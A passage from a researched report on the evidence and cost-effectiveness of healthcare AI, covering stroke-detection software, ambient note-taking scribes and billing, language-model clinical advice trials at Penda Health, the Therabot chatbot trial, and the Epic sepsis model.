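In July 2026 CMS proposed its first standard structure for paying for software that analyses patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation (Becker's, *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). CMS would call such products "Software as a Medical Service" and temporarily put them in payment bands meant for services whose costs it does not yet know well (Reed Smith, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). Products in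 this category would not be guaranteed a separate payment, and CMS promised a fuller plan the following year. CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November (Muoio 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*) and may have changed these terms.

### NICE's verdict on similar evidence

NICE's external assessors found 15 studies of the software's accuracy. All of them tested the software alone, although in practice a clinician reads the scan with its help. The assessors also found seven studies that compared treatment times before and after the software was introduced, and most reported faster treatment. However, the assessors could not tell whether the patients in the two periods were comparable or whether anything else had changed. Results on disability and death conflicted.

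NICE allowed e-Stroke and RapidAI to be used during evidence generation, provided a clinician reviews every scan, and added Viz in May 2024 once its CE mark was in a high enough class. It restricted ten other products to research. The committee named four gaps:

- whether the software helps clinicians identify patients suitable for treatment
- how often it fails to analyse a scan, and why (in one study it failed on 20 of 176)
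- its effect on time to treatment
- its effect on how many people are treated

| | Medicare, 2020 | NICE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value for money | Not part of the test | Uncertain but plausible |
| Decision | Up to $1,040 extra per patient | Conditional use of three products |
| Data required afterwards | None | Four gaps to fill |
| Products without evidence of effect on treatment | Could claim if similar enough to Viz | Research only |

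NICE asked for more evidence, but it had less freedom than the table suggests. By 2023 the software was in 99 of England's 107 stroke units, and NICE's committee thought it wrong to tell them to stop using it. The assessors noted that such wide use also limited the room for good new trials. The national study has since supplied data on the last two evidence gaps, with the weaknesses described above. On the first gap, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (2025) found that 21 NHS clinicians detected blockages more accurately and faster with e-Stroke's software than without it. They read only 20 cases, half of which had a blockage, a far higher share than staff see on a normal shift.

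### From minutes to QALYs

The assessors' economic model starts with how many blockages clinicians find with and without the software. Patients whose blockages are missed lose the benefit of clot removal, and false alarms lead to an ambulance journey and time in a stroke unit. The model then estimates how the change in treatment affects disability scores, costs and QALYs. Because no study had measured the software's accuracy in normal use, experts estimated it for a hypothetical average product. The committee concluded from the model that a small rise in clot removals would probably make the software good value.

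The value of faster treatment can be roughly estimated, and whether it justifies the price of the software depends partly on the type of hospital. A British model published in 2015 by Ganesalingam and colleagues put the benefit of clot removal at about 1 QALY per patient, for a net cost of around £7,000. In the pooled trials, the procedure left about 38 more patients in every 100 less disabled, while treating patients 15 minutes sooner did so for about 4 in 100. Saving 15 minutes is therefore worth roughly a tenth as much as the procedure itself, or 0.1 QALY per patient. Licences cost about £30,000 a year for a clot-removal centre and £15,000 for a hospital that transfers patients, according to Patsnap Synapse's *NICE recommends two AI-powered software tools for stroke diagnosis in NHS*.

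| Hospital and assumed effect in a year | QALYs gained | Extra cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-removal centre: 50 direct arrivals treated 11 minutes sooner | 3.7 | £30,000 | £8,000 |
| Clot-removal centre: the same patients, 3 minutes sooner | 1.0 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Transferring hospital: one additional clot removal | 1.0 | £22,000 | £22,000 |
| Transferring hospital: four additional clot removals | 4.0 | £43,000 | £11,000 |
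| Transferring hospital: four additional, and 15 other patients 37 minutes sooner | 7.7 | £43,000 | £5,600 |

At a clot-removal centre, the software's value depends almost entirely on how much time it saves, so software that is worth buying in Houston could be poor value at a centre as fast as the one in New York. A transferring hospital can benefit from both faster treatment and additional patients treated, and one additional patient is worth as much as treating ten patients 15 minutes sooner. Just over one additional clot removal a year is enough to justify the hospital's licence at £20,000 per QALY. The national study's figures imply about five to seven additional removals per hospital, so the software would still be cost-effective if most of that rise had other causes, provided the receiving centre has the staff and beds to treat the extra patients.

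NICE's assessors warned that the additional patients might benefit less than those doctors already treat, because their blockages may be harder to see or their strokes further advanced. Several experts also told NICE that much of the benefit probably comes from letting a specialist elsewhere see the scan immediately. This requires fast image sharing, which the AI products include and the NHS's own systems do poorly. None of these studies compared the AI products with equally fast image sharing without automated alerts, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of the AI itself.

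## Clinical note-taking software: what saved time is worth

Saving a minute in stroke care can spare a patient some disability. Note-taking software saves doctors time, and the value of that time depends on how they or their hospitals use it.

### How it works and who uses it

With the patient's consent, the doctor starts an app on a phone and holds the consultation as usual. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The doctor corrects the draft and files it in the patient's record. Some products also suggest billing codes, referrals and tests. Americans call these products ambient scribes, after the human scribes some doctors employ to type for them, and the NHS calls them ambient voice technology.

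About 60 companies were competing in the American market for AI scribes by early 2025, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US body that evaluates digital health products (*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems*, 2025). The institute could think of no recent technology that had spread so fast in healthcare without a legal requirement. By April 2026, it described AI scribes as standard across American health systems (*Administrative AI*, 2026). Spending on healthcare AI more than doubled in a year, partly because of such tools (Heath, *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI*, 2026).

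The institute found that when hospitals offered a scribe widely, typically 20% to 50% of clinicians used it. Use can be higher. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, 556 clinicians had the software by January 2026, and it drafted 64% of the notes for which it was suitable.

In England, a national register of note-taking software suppliers opened in January 2026 with 19 companies and had 30 by the middle of the year. An NHS trust in East Lancashire is hosting a programme to deploy the software across the country, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. The register's growth shows that companies are keen to sell to the NHS, but it is weak evidence of how many British doctors use the software.

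### Three randomised trials

In the first large trial, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Lukac and colleagues (2025, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a product called Nabla or to their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians started using a product called Abridge in three waves, in random order. This is a stepped-wedge design, like that of the Houston stroke study. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two products in random order.

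| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two products against usual notes | One product against usual notes | Two products against each other |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks | Two periods, one for each product |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 3 minutes a day less with the better product |
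| Burnout | Scores better with both products | 0.44 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5 | Lower with both, but no group without a scribe |

Nabla saved about half a minute on a five-minute note. The UCLA doctors used it at only 30% of visits. If their other notes took as long as before, it saved closer to a third of the time on each note it drafted. But the doctors chose those visits, and may have picked the ones where the software helped most.

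The Wisconsin saving is larger, and the software drafted more of the notes, with the typical clinician using it for 71% of them. The estimated saving is 0.34 hours a day (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43) after the researchers removed the most extreme measurements, which resulted from how they converted the records to an eight-hour day. The fall in work outside clinic hours was no longer statistically significant after they removed the same kind of outliers. At Duke, too, the scribes had little effect on after-hours work, which is the work doctors complain about most.

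Improved burnout scores are the most consistent finding, but also the one most open to bias. Doctors know whether software is writing their notes, and people who volunteer for a trial of a scribe usually want one. Lukac and colleagues say that their burnout results need confirmation in larger trials. Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the burnout rate among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of the effect is probably real, since it appeared in both trials that had a control group. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because the longest trial ran for less than six months.

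### Errors and patients' experience

The UCLA doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, and the trial recorded one mild harm to a patient. Health systems told the Peterson institute that the software can attribute a remark to the wrong person, leave out something important or invent a detail. Brady (2026) writes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that such errors are hard to spot in a fluent note and can lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits.

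The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes. The average scores out of 5 were 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for how well the notes pulled information together. Because the grader was the same kind of system as the software, it may overlook the same mistakes, so a sample graded by doctors would be stronger evidence. Checking notes for errors also takes time. If doctors spent an extra half-minute checking each five-minute note, they would lose the average time saved with Nabla.

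Patients seem to have few objections. In Wisconsin, only 22 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, refused to let the software listen. Researchers there interviewed 20 of the 856 patients they invited. Those 20 found their clinicians more attentive and the notes easier to read, but they may not be typical. None of the three trials shows whether patients' health improved.

### What companies and the NHS promise

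Oracle reports that its scribe saves 66 minutes a day, three times the Wisconsin result. Abridge cites a hospital group whose clinicians did 60% less after-hours work, though after-hours work barely changed in the trials. The Peterson institute puts the saving at only about two hours per doctor per year, citing a study of more than 2.5 million uses. That average probably includes many doctors who rarely opened the app, whereas company figures tend to come from enthusiastic users.

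Publicity can exaggerate the results of even good trials. The Healthcare Purchasing News article *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* puts the time saved in the Wisconsin trial at 30 minutes a day, 50% more than the researchers estimated.

NHS England (2026) expects the software to save up to two or three minutes per consultation, freeing time for more patients. The Wisconsin clinicians typically saw about 50 patients a week, so saving 20 minutes a day is roughly two minutes a patient for someone who works full time. The NHS figure is therefore at the top of what the trials support. Faster documentation also does not guarantee a shorter appointment. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study with simulated consultations, the software cut documentation time by 69% but did not significantly shorten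 the consultations.

### Cash, capacity and wellbeing

Economists distinguish three kinds of gain from saved time. A cash-releasing saving lowers the organisation's spending, for instance through less overtime or fewer hires. Released capacity lets staff do more for the same spending. The third gain is in staff wellbeing, when people use the time to go home earlier or work under less pressure.

If note-taking software saves a doctor 10 minutes a day over 220 working days, it saves about 37 hours a year, worth about £3,700 on paper at £100 an hour. The payer saves none of that money unless the doctor uses the time for patients or the hospital needs fewer paid hours. A salaried doctor who no longer finishes notes at home, unpaid, gains free time, but the hospital's wage bill stays the same.

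Suppliers negotiate prices with each buyer, so the next table uses two assumed prices for a yearly licence. It shows how much of the saved time a hospital would have to put to use to cover each one:

| Time saved | Hours a year | Value on paper | Share to use at £1,000 | Share to use at £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a year | 2 | £200 | Cannot cover it | Cannot cover it |
| 10 minutes a day | 37 | £3,700 | 27% | 55% |
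| 20 minutes a day | 73 | £7,300 | 14% | 27% |

Even a quarter of the saved time is hard to use. Ten minutes spread over 25 consultations is 24 seconds each, which is too short for another appointment. The clinic has to redesign its day, perhaps by adding one appointment to the end of each session. If it adds one a day, the £1,000 licence buys 220 appointments at about £4.50 each, which is very cheap, though the extra patients will also need tests and prescriptions. The same problem arises with the reading time that AI saves in breast screening.

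Little-used licences raise the cost per regular user. In a non-randomised study, Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that only 32% of clinicians with a scribe used it for more than half of their visits. These clinicians saved three times as much documentation time as users overall. If a trust bought everyone a £1,000 licence and only 32% used it regularly, it would pay about £3,100 per regular user. It would make more sense to buy fewer licences and give them to the doctors who are furthest behind with their notes. Several American health systems found that these doctors gained more than technology enthusiasts, who had already found faster ways to write notes.

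Wisconsin's health system made a clear cash-releasing saving. It had been paying for remote human scribes, and the number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35 after it introduced the software. Costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a human scribe, and managers cut $2 million from the budget. A hospital without human scribes cannot save money this way, but one that pays typists for clinic letters might make a similar saving.

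Replacing human scribes with AI can also move work back to the doctor. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on notes per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

Improving doctors' wellbeing saves the payer money if fewer of them leave. If replacing a doctor costs £50,000, a trust that buys 1,000 licences at £1,000 a year each would have to prevent 20 departures a year to recover the cost. It's too early to know whether scribes reduce departures. In a survey of 162 clinicians at Mass General Brigham, the share who intended to leave had not changed after six weeks. NICE's standard analysis would count doctors' wellbeing only if it lowered costs or improved care.

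Using the saved time to see more patients also leaves less of it for doctors' wellbeing. Health system leaders told the Peterson institute that seeing more patients was not a priority, and that tracking patient numbers might undo the improvement in burnout. A business case that includes both 37 hours of extra appointments and less exhausted doctors probably counts the same time twice.

### Higher bills for the payer

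In the United States, a hospital may recover the price of the software even if it saves doctors no time. Insurers pay for an office visit at one of five levels, depending on its complexity, and the doctor's note has to justify the level. The software records problems that a hurried doctor would have left out, so more visits qualify for a higher payment.

After one hospital group introduced a scribe made by Suki, level 4 visits by existing patients rose by 7%, level 5 visits rose by 5%, and revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month. The revenue figure comes from a case study, and Suki had used it as a selling point. Suki has also claimed $1,688 a month. The Peterson institute cites the $1,004 increase as evidence that AI is inflating medical spending, and the figure reappeared in coverage of its October 2026 report, such as *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce,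 2026).

Other estimates are lower. A study in *JAMA Network Open* linked scribes to $3,044 a year in extra billing per doctor, according to Axios. Mass General Brigham found $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year, and attributed it to clinicians seeing more patients. Payers get more care for that money, which they would not if they were charged a higher price for the same visit.

With the *JAMA Network Open* figure and an assumed licence price of $2,000, the hospital gains $1,044 a year per doctor and insurers pay $3,044 more. If patients get the same care as before, the hospital and insurers together are worse off by the $2,000 price of the software, even though the hospital's own accounts would show a good return.

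Higher bills may be accurate. Professional coders in Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes and found that the billed diagnoses matched the notes better when the software had written the notes (6.87 out of 10, against 5.94). Doctors may have been undercharging for years. Either way, higher bills raise the payer's costs, and patients pay part of the increase through their share of the bill and their premiums.

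Insurers have an interest in blaming hospitals' software, so their figures need care. Actuaries at 27 American health plans ranked AI billing and documentation tools as the main force pushing up costs in 2027 (AJMC, 2026). A Blue Cross study estimated that AI-assisted coding added $942 million in costs through 2025, but this covers all hospital coding, not just scribes (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). Companies that make the billing tools blame the payment system instead (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*). They have a point, since a system that pays more for longer problem lists will reward any tool that lengthens them. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare's agency, expects AI to raise costs before it lowers them and thinks this is worthwhile (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

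Some insurers now pay for level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower when the billing looks suspicious. Cigna puts the average difference at $50 a visit, according to a news article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). At that rate, the $1,004 a month equals about 20 visits moving up a level, or one each working day. The Peterson institute warns that blanket cuts could hurt small and rural practices, which are less likely to have the software and the extra income it brings. It prefers lowering prices for the visit levels that AI has inflated and requiring hospitals to disclose when AI supports their coding.

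English general practices are paid mostly according to how many patients they have registered, so a fuller note brings in little extra money. The risk that fuller notes will raise payments is greater wherever hospital payments depend on recorded diagnoses.

### What NHS buyers have to check

To join the national register, a supplier must have its product registered as a class 1 medical device, pass the NHS's digital technology checklist and supply evidence of benefit in the relevant care setting. That evidence can be case studies or reports, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. Class 1 is the lowest risk class, so the product needs no independent check. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any supplier.

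Each NHS organisation that buys an ambient scribe must confirm that the product's certification covers what it does, train its staff and take responsibility for safe use (NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*). In April 2026 NHS England had not yet published its promised business case template and evaluation guidance, which were due during 2026 and 2027 (NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*). Trusts that had already bought a scribe had to decide for themselves what to measure, and those that recorded no baseline cannot now tell how much time it saved.

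NICE does not appear to have published guidance on note-taking software. Under its evidence standards framework, a product that only drafts notes would probably fall in tier A, where the standard on effectiveness does not apply. A product that also suggests a diagnosis or a test would fall in tier C and need a study. The Peterson institute has come closest to assessing the software, but it did not evaluate individual products or calculate their cost-effectiveness. Its 2025 findings drew on a panel that included Abridge, Microsoft, Nabla and Suki, which all sell note-taking software.

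## Language-model advice in clinics: errors, and what patients report

A language model can check a clinician's decisions while the patient is still in the clinic. The largest studies of this use come from Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In a 2025 study, independent doctors judged that Penda's clinicians made fewer errors when a model checked their work. Neither that study nor a later randomised trial showed that more patients recovered.

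### How the assistant works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, instead of a doctor. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Whenever the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a program called AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The reply takes about three seconds and comes with a colour. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes every decision.

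An earlier version gave advice only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version gave advice automatically, but in its first weeks, officers who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as officers who could not. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool, compared with 40% among those without it. The study's main results therefore reflect both the software and the coaching.

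### Counting errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which OpenAI paid for. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The article's summary gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They gave each visit four scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the seven weeks after the coaching began. The reductions and the last column come from the article, and the error rates follow from them:

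| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 14 |

In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and could have been due to chance.

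The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement scored only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement of this kind usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A bigger concern is that the doctors saw only the notes, so they couldn't distinguish an officer who asked the right question but didn't write it down from one who never asked. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement probably reflects fuller notes rather than better care.

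### What patients said

A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own rating of their health or quality of life. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and asks them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they feel better. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

About 61% of patients did not answer. The share was the same in both groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out bias. If 5% of the non-responders in the AI group were still ill, compared with 4% of those in the other group, the overall rates would be 4.5% with the tool and 4.1% without it, reversing the result.

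Patients also judge care by different criteria than doctors do. Patients who reviewers thought had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). An officer who refuses an unnecessary antibiotic may practise better medicine but leave the patient less satisfied.

Trials usually measure patient-reported outcomes with a tested questionnaire instead of one question. Generic questionnaires, such as the EQ-5D, which is used to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), work for any illness. Disease-specific questionnaires ask about the symptoms of one condition and detect smaller changes in it. The PHQ-9, for example, has nine questions about depression and gives a score from 0 to 27. The EQ-5D asks about health today, so on day eight a patient whose chest infection cleared up on day seven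 will give the same answers as one who was well by day two.

A trial with thousands of patients can find a statistically significant difference too small for anyone to feel. Researchers therefore estimate the smallest change that patients notice, often by averaging the change in score among those who say they feel "a little better". This threshold is about 5 points on the PHQ-9 and, in one widely used British estimate, about 0.07 on the EQ-5D's utility scale. It applies to one person's change, so an average gain well below it can still be worth paying for if a few patients gain a great deal and the rest gain nothing.

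### A trial with nearly complete follow-up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the same tool more rigorously. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with about 1%. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which clinical officers had used the tool, so patients' expectations about it could not affect their answers.

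The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

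The adjustment changes the direction of the result because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and is still not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect is likely between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

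The notes were again better with the tool. Reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of those cases and partly in another 57%. The trial offered no extra incentives to follow the advice.

The difference may also be small because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics. Unless the researchers kept the earlier groups, many officers in the comparison group had already used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flags, with the share of visits in which the first check came back red falling from 45% to 35%.

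The model cost $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool. That suggests a small net saving, but the researchers did not plan the antibiotic comparison in advance, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building, maintaining and supervising the system. The effect on staff time is also uncertain. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups of the trial, but in the earlier study visits took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. That difference would add 57 hours of clinicians' time per 1,000 visits.

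### Better notes or better care?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good notes mean good care, using two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors, who never met the patients, reviewed some of the notes.

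The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the advice, patients had fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and Abaluck and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of cases detected. Because a doctor treated every patient, the study could not compare recovery with and without the advice.

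This is the best evidence that ratings of notes, the basis of Penda's error figures, overstate the benefit of advice. It comes from only two clinics, and a different model or different coaching might do better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists made fewer errors with a language model's help. The same doubt applies to this trial, because it measured the quality of the doctors' assessments, not what happened to patients. The cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the model's answers, though they usually spotted them.

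### Why fewer errors can leave recovery unchanged

Even if every prevented error at Penda was real, the effect on average recovery would be small, because most people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that passes whatever the clinician does. Take 1,000 visits and assume that 100 of the patients need the right treatment to recover within eight days. The tool prevents 72 treatment errors, the rate in Korom and colleagues' study, spread evenly over all the patients. Assume also that half of the errors among those 100 patients would have stopped them from recovering in time:

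| | Illness that passes anyway | Illness that needs the right treatment | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Treatment errors prevented | 65 | 7 | 72 |
| Additional patients better by day eight | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The share of patients still unwell would fall from 4.3% to 3.95%. A trial would need about 100,000 patient responses to detect this difference reliably, or about 260,000 visits if only 38.5% of patients answered the phone. The Penda trial had fewer than 10,000 patients because its designers planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, since the tool prevents about one treatment error in eight.

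Preventing failures that would soon clear up anyway also gains few QALYs. Suppose the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, and each would have lowered a patient's utility by 0.3 for a week. Preventing them would gain about 3 QALYs per 100,000 patients. Saving one infant's life among the same 100,000 would gain about 25 QALYs after discounting. Most of the tool's value could therefore come from rare cases that barely affect the average.

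A few cases suggest that the tool could save lives, but they cannot show how often it does. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with the referral that led to a diagnosis of a heart problem. In the 2025 study, one patient died in each group after the software had raised red alerts that the clinician could not see or may not have seen. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, far too few to show whether the tool made a difference. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events, and they decided not to extend the trial.

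*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general choice between outcomes that researchers can clearly trace to the model and outcomes that matter more, such as deaths, but that many other things also affect. One way to ease this trade-off is to follow only patients with conditions in which a mistake is dangerous, such as newborns with a fever. The result would apply to fewer people, but illnesses that get better on their own would no longer hide the effect of the model's advice.

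### Therabot: when the patient's report is the benefit

For a therapy chatbot, the patient's own account of the symptoms is the main outcome. Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, and its trial appeared in March 2025. The 210 participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the app for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table shows the average change in symptom scores, where a larger fall is better:

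| | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Eating disorders (Weight Concerns Scale) | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 |

Only seven people dropped out of the trial, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, so missing replies are a much smaller problem than in Penda's phone calls. Participants said they could trust the chatbot about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

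Therabot users with depression improved by more than 5 points on average, enough for patients to notice, but they improved by 3.5 points more than people on the waiting list. If individual changes followed a bell curve, about 57% of users and 35% of people on the waiting list improved by at least 5 points in the first four weeks. That would mean about one more person with a noticeable improvement for every four or five users, a large effect for an app.

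The effect looks larger against a waiting list than it would against the care people could otherwise get. Everyone knew which group they were in, so people with the app expected it to help and people on the list knew they were going without, which can affect how they answer questions about their mood. Some people on the list may also put off looking for other help because they have been promised the app. In 2014 Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared many trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment. Comparison with a waiting list also doesn't show whether the effect came from the therapy or from spending hours on any absorbing activity.

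Chatbots tend to do less well when trials compare them with stronger alternatives. In the first randomised trial of Woebot, an older chatbot with scripted replies, students who used it improved moderately more on depression than students given only written information, but the difference in anxiety was not significant, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. The trial had 185 people in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

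A fairer trial gives both groups something to use. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, the makers of Woebot randomly gave 160 people either a generative or a scripted version for two weeks, without telling them which. This design measures what the generative AI adds. A payer such as NICE would also want a comparison with current treatment, such as guided self-help or a course with a therapist.

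### How often trials ask patients

*The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence* (Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the most recent review to cover all specialties. It examined 627 AI trials registered in an American database up to September 2022 and found that 152 (24%) planned to use at least one measure completed by patients or other participants. That figure overstates the use of patient-reported outcomes, because it includes ratings of how easy a product is to use. The share of trials planning such a measure was 54% for tools that patients use themselves, 8% for tools that health professionals use and 6% for diagnostic tools.

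Only 20 of the 627 trials, about 3%, planned to use the EQ-5D. Economists working on the rest would have to take their utilities from other studies, as they did for CaRi-Heart. A trial that follows patients through treatment could easily add a five-question form, though there is a reasonable case for leaving questionnaires out of a study of whether software reads a scan correctly.

The review predates most trials of language models, and later reviews cover narrower fields. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, from 2025, found no trial that used a patient-reported outcome measure. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* found that in 64% of trials of AI-based digital health products, both staff and participants knew who was in which group. *Patient-Facing AI-Enabled Digital Health Technologies and Quality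 of Life in Cancer* found mixed effects on quality of life, and none of the studies it covered compared a product with and without its AI.

AI devices are rarely tested on other patient outcomes either. A study published in August 2026 examined 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found that only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

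## Sepsis alerts: why hospitals adopt tools without proof of benefit

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Staff often recognise it late because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Treatment, mainly antibiotics and fluids, works better the sooner it starts, so software that warned staff a few hours earlier could save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals began using such software before independent researchers had properly tested it.

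### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The company built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*) and released it in 2018. The model runs inside the patient record and uses vital signs, test results and medication orders to update each patient's risk score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

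In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. They examined 38,455 hospital stays over ten months, and 2,552 of them (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) but raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

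The researchers also measured the model's area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. They found a value of 0.63, while the figure in Epic's own documents was 0.76 to 0.83 (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

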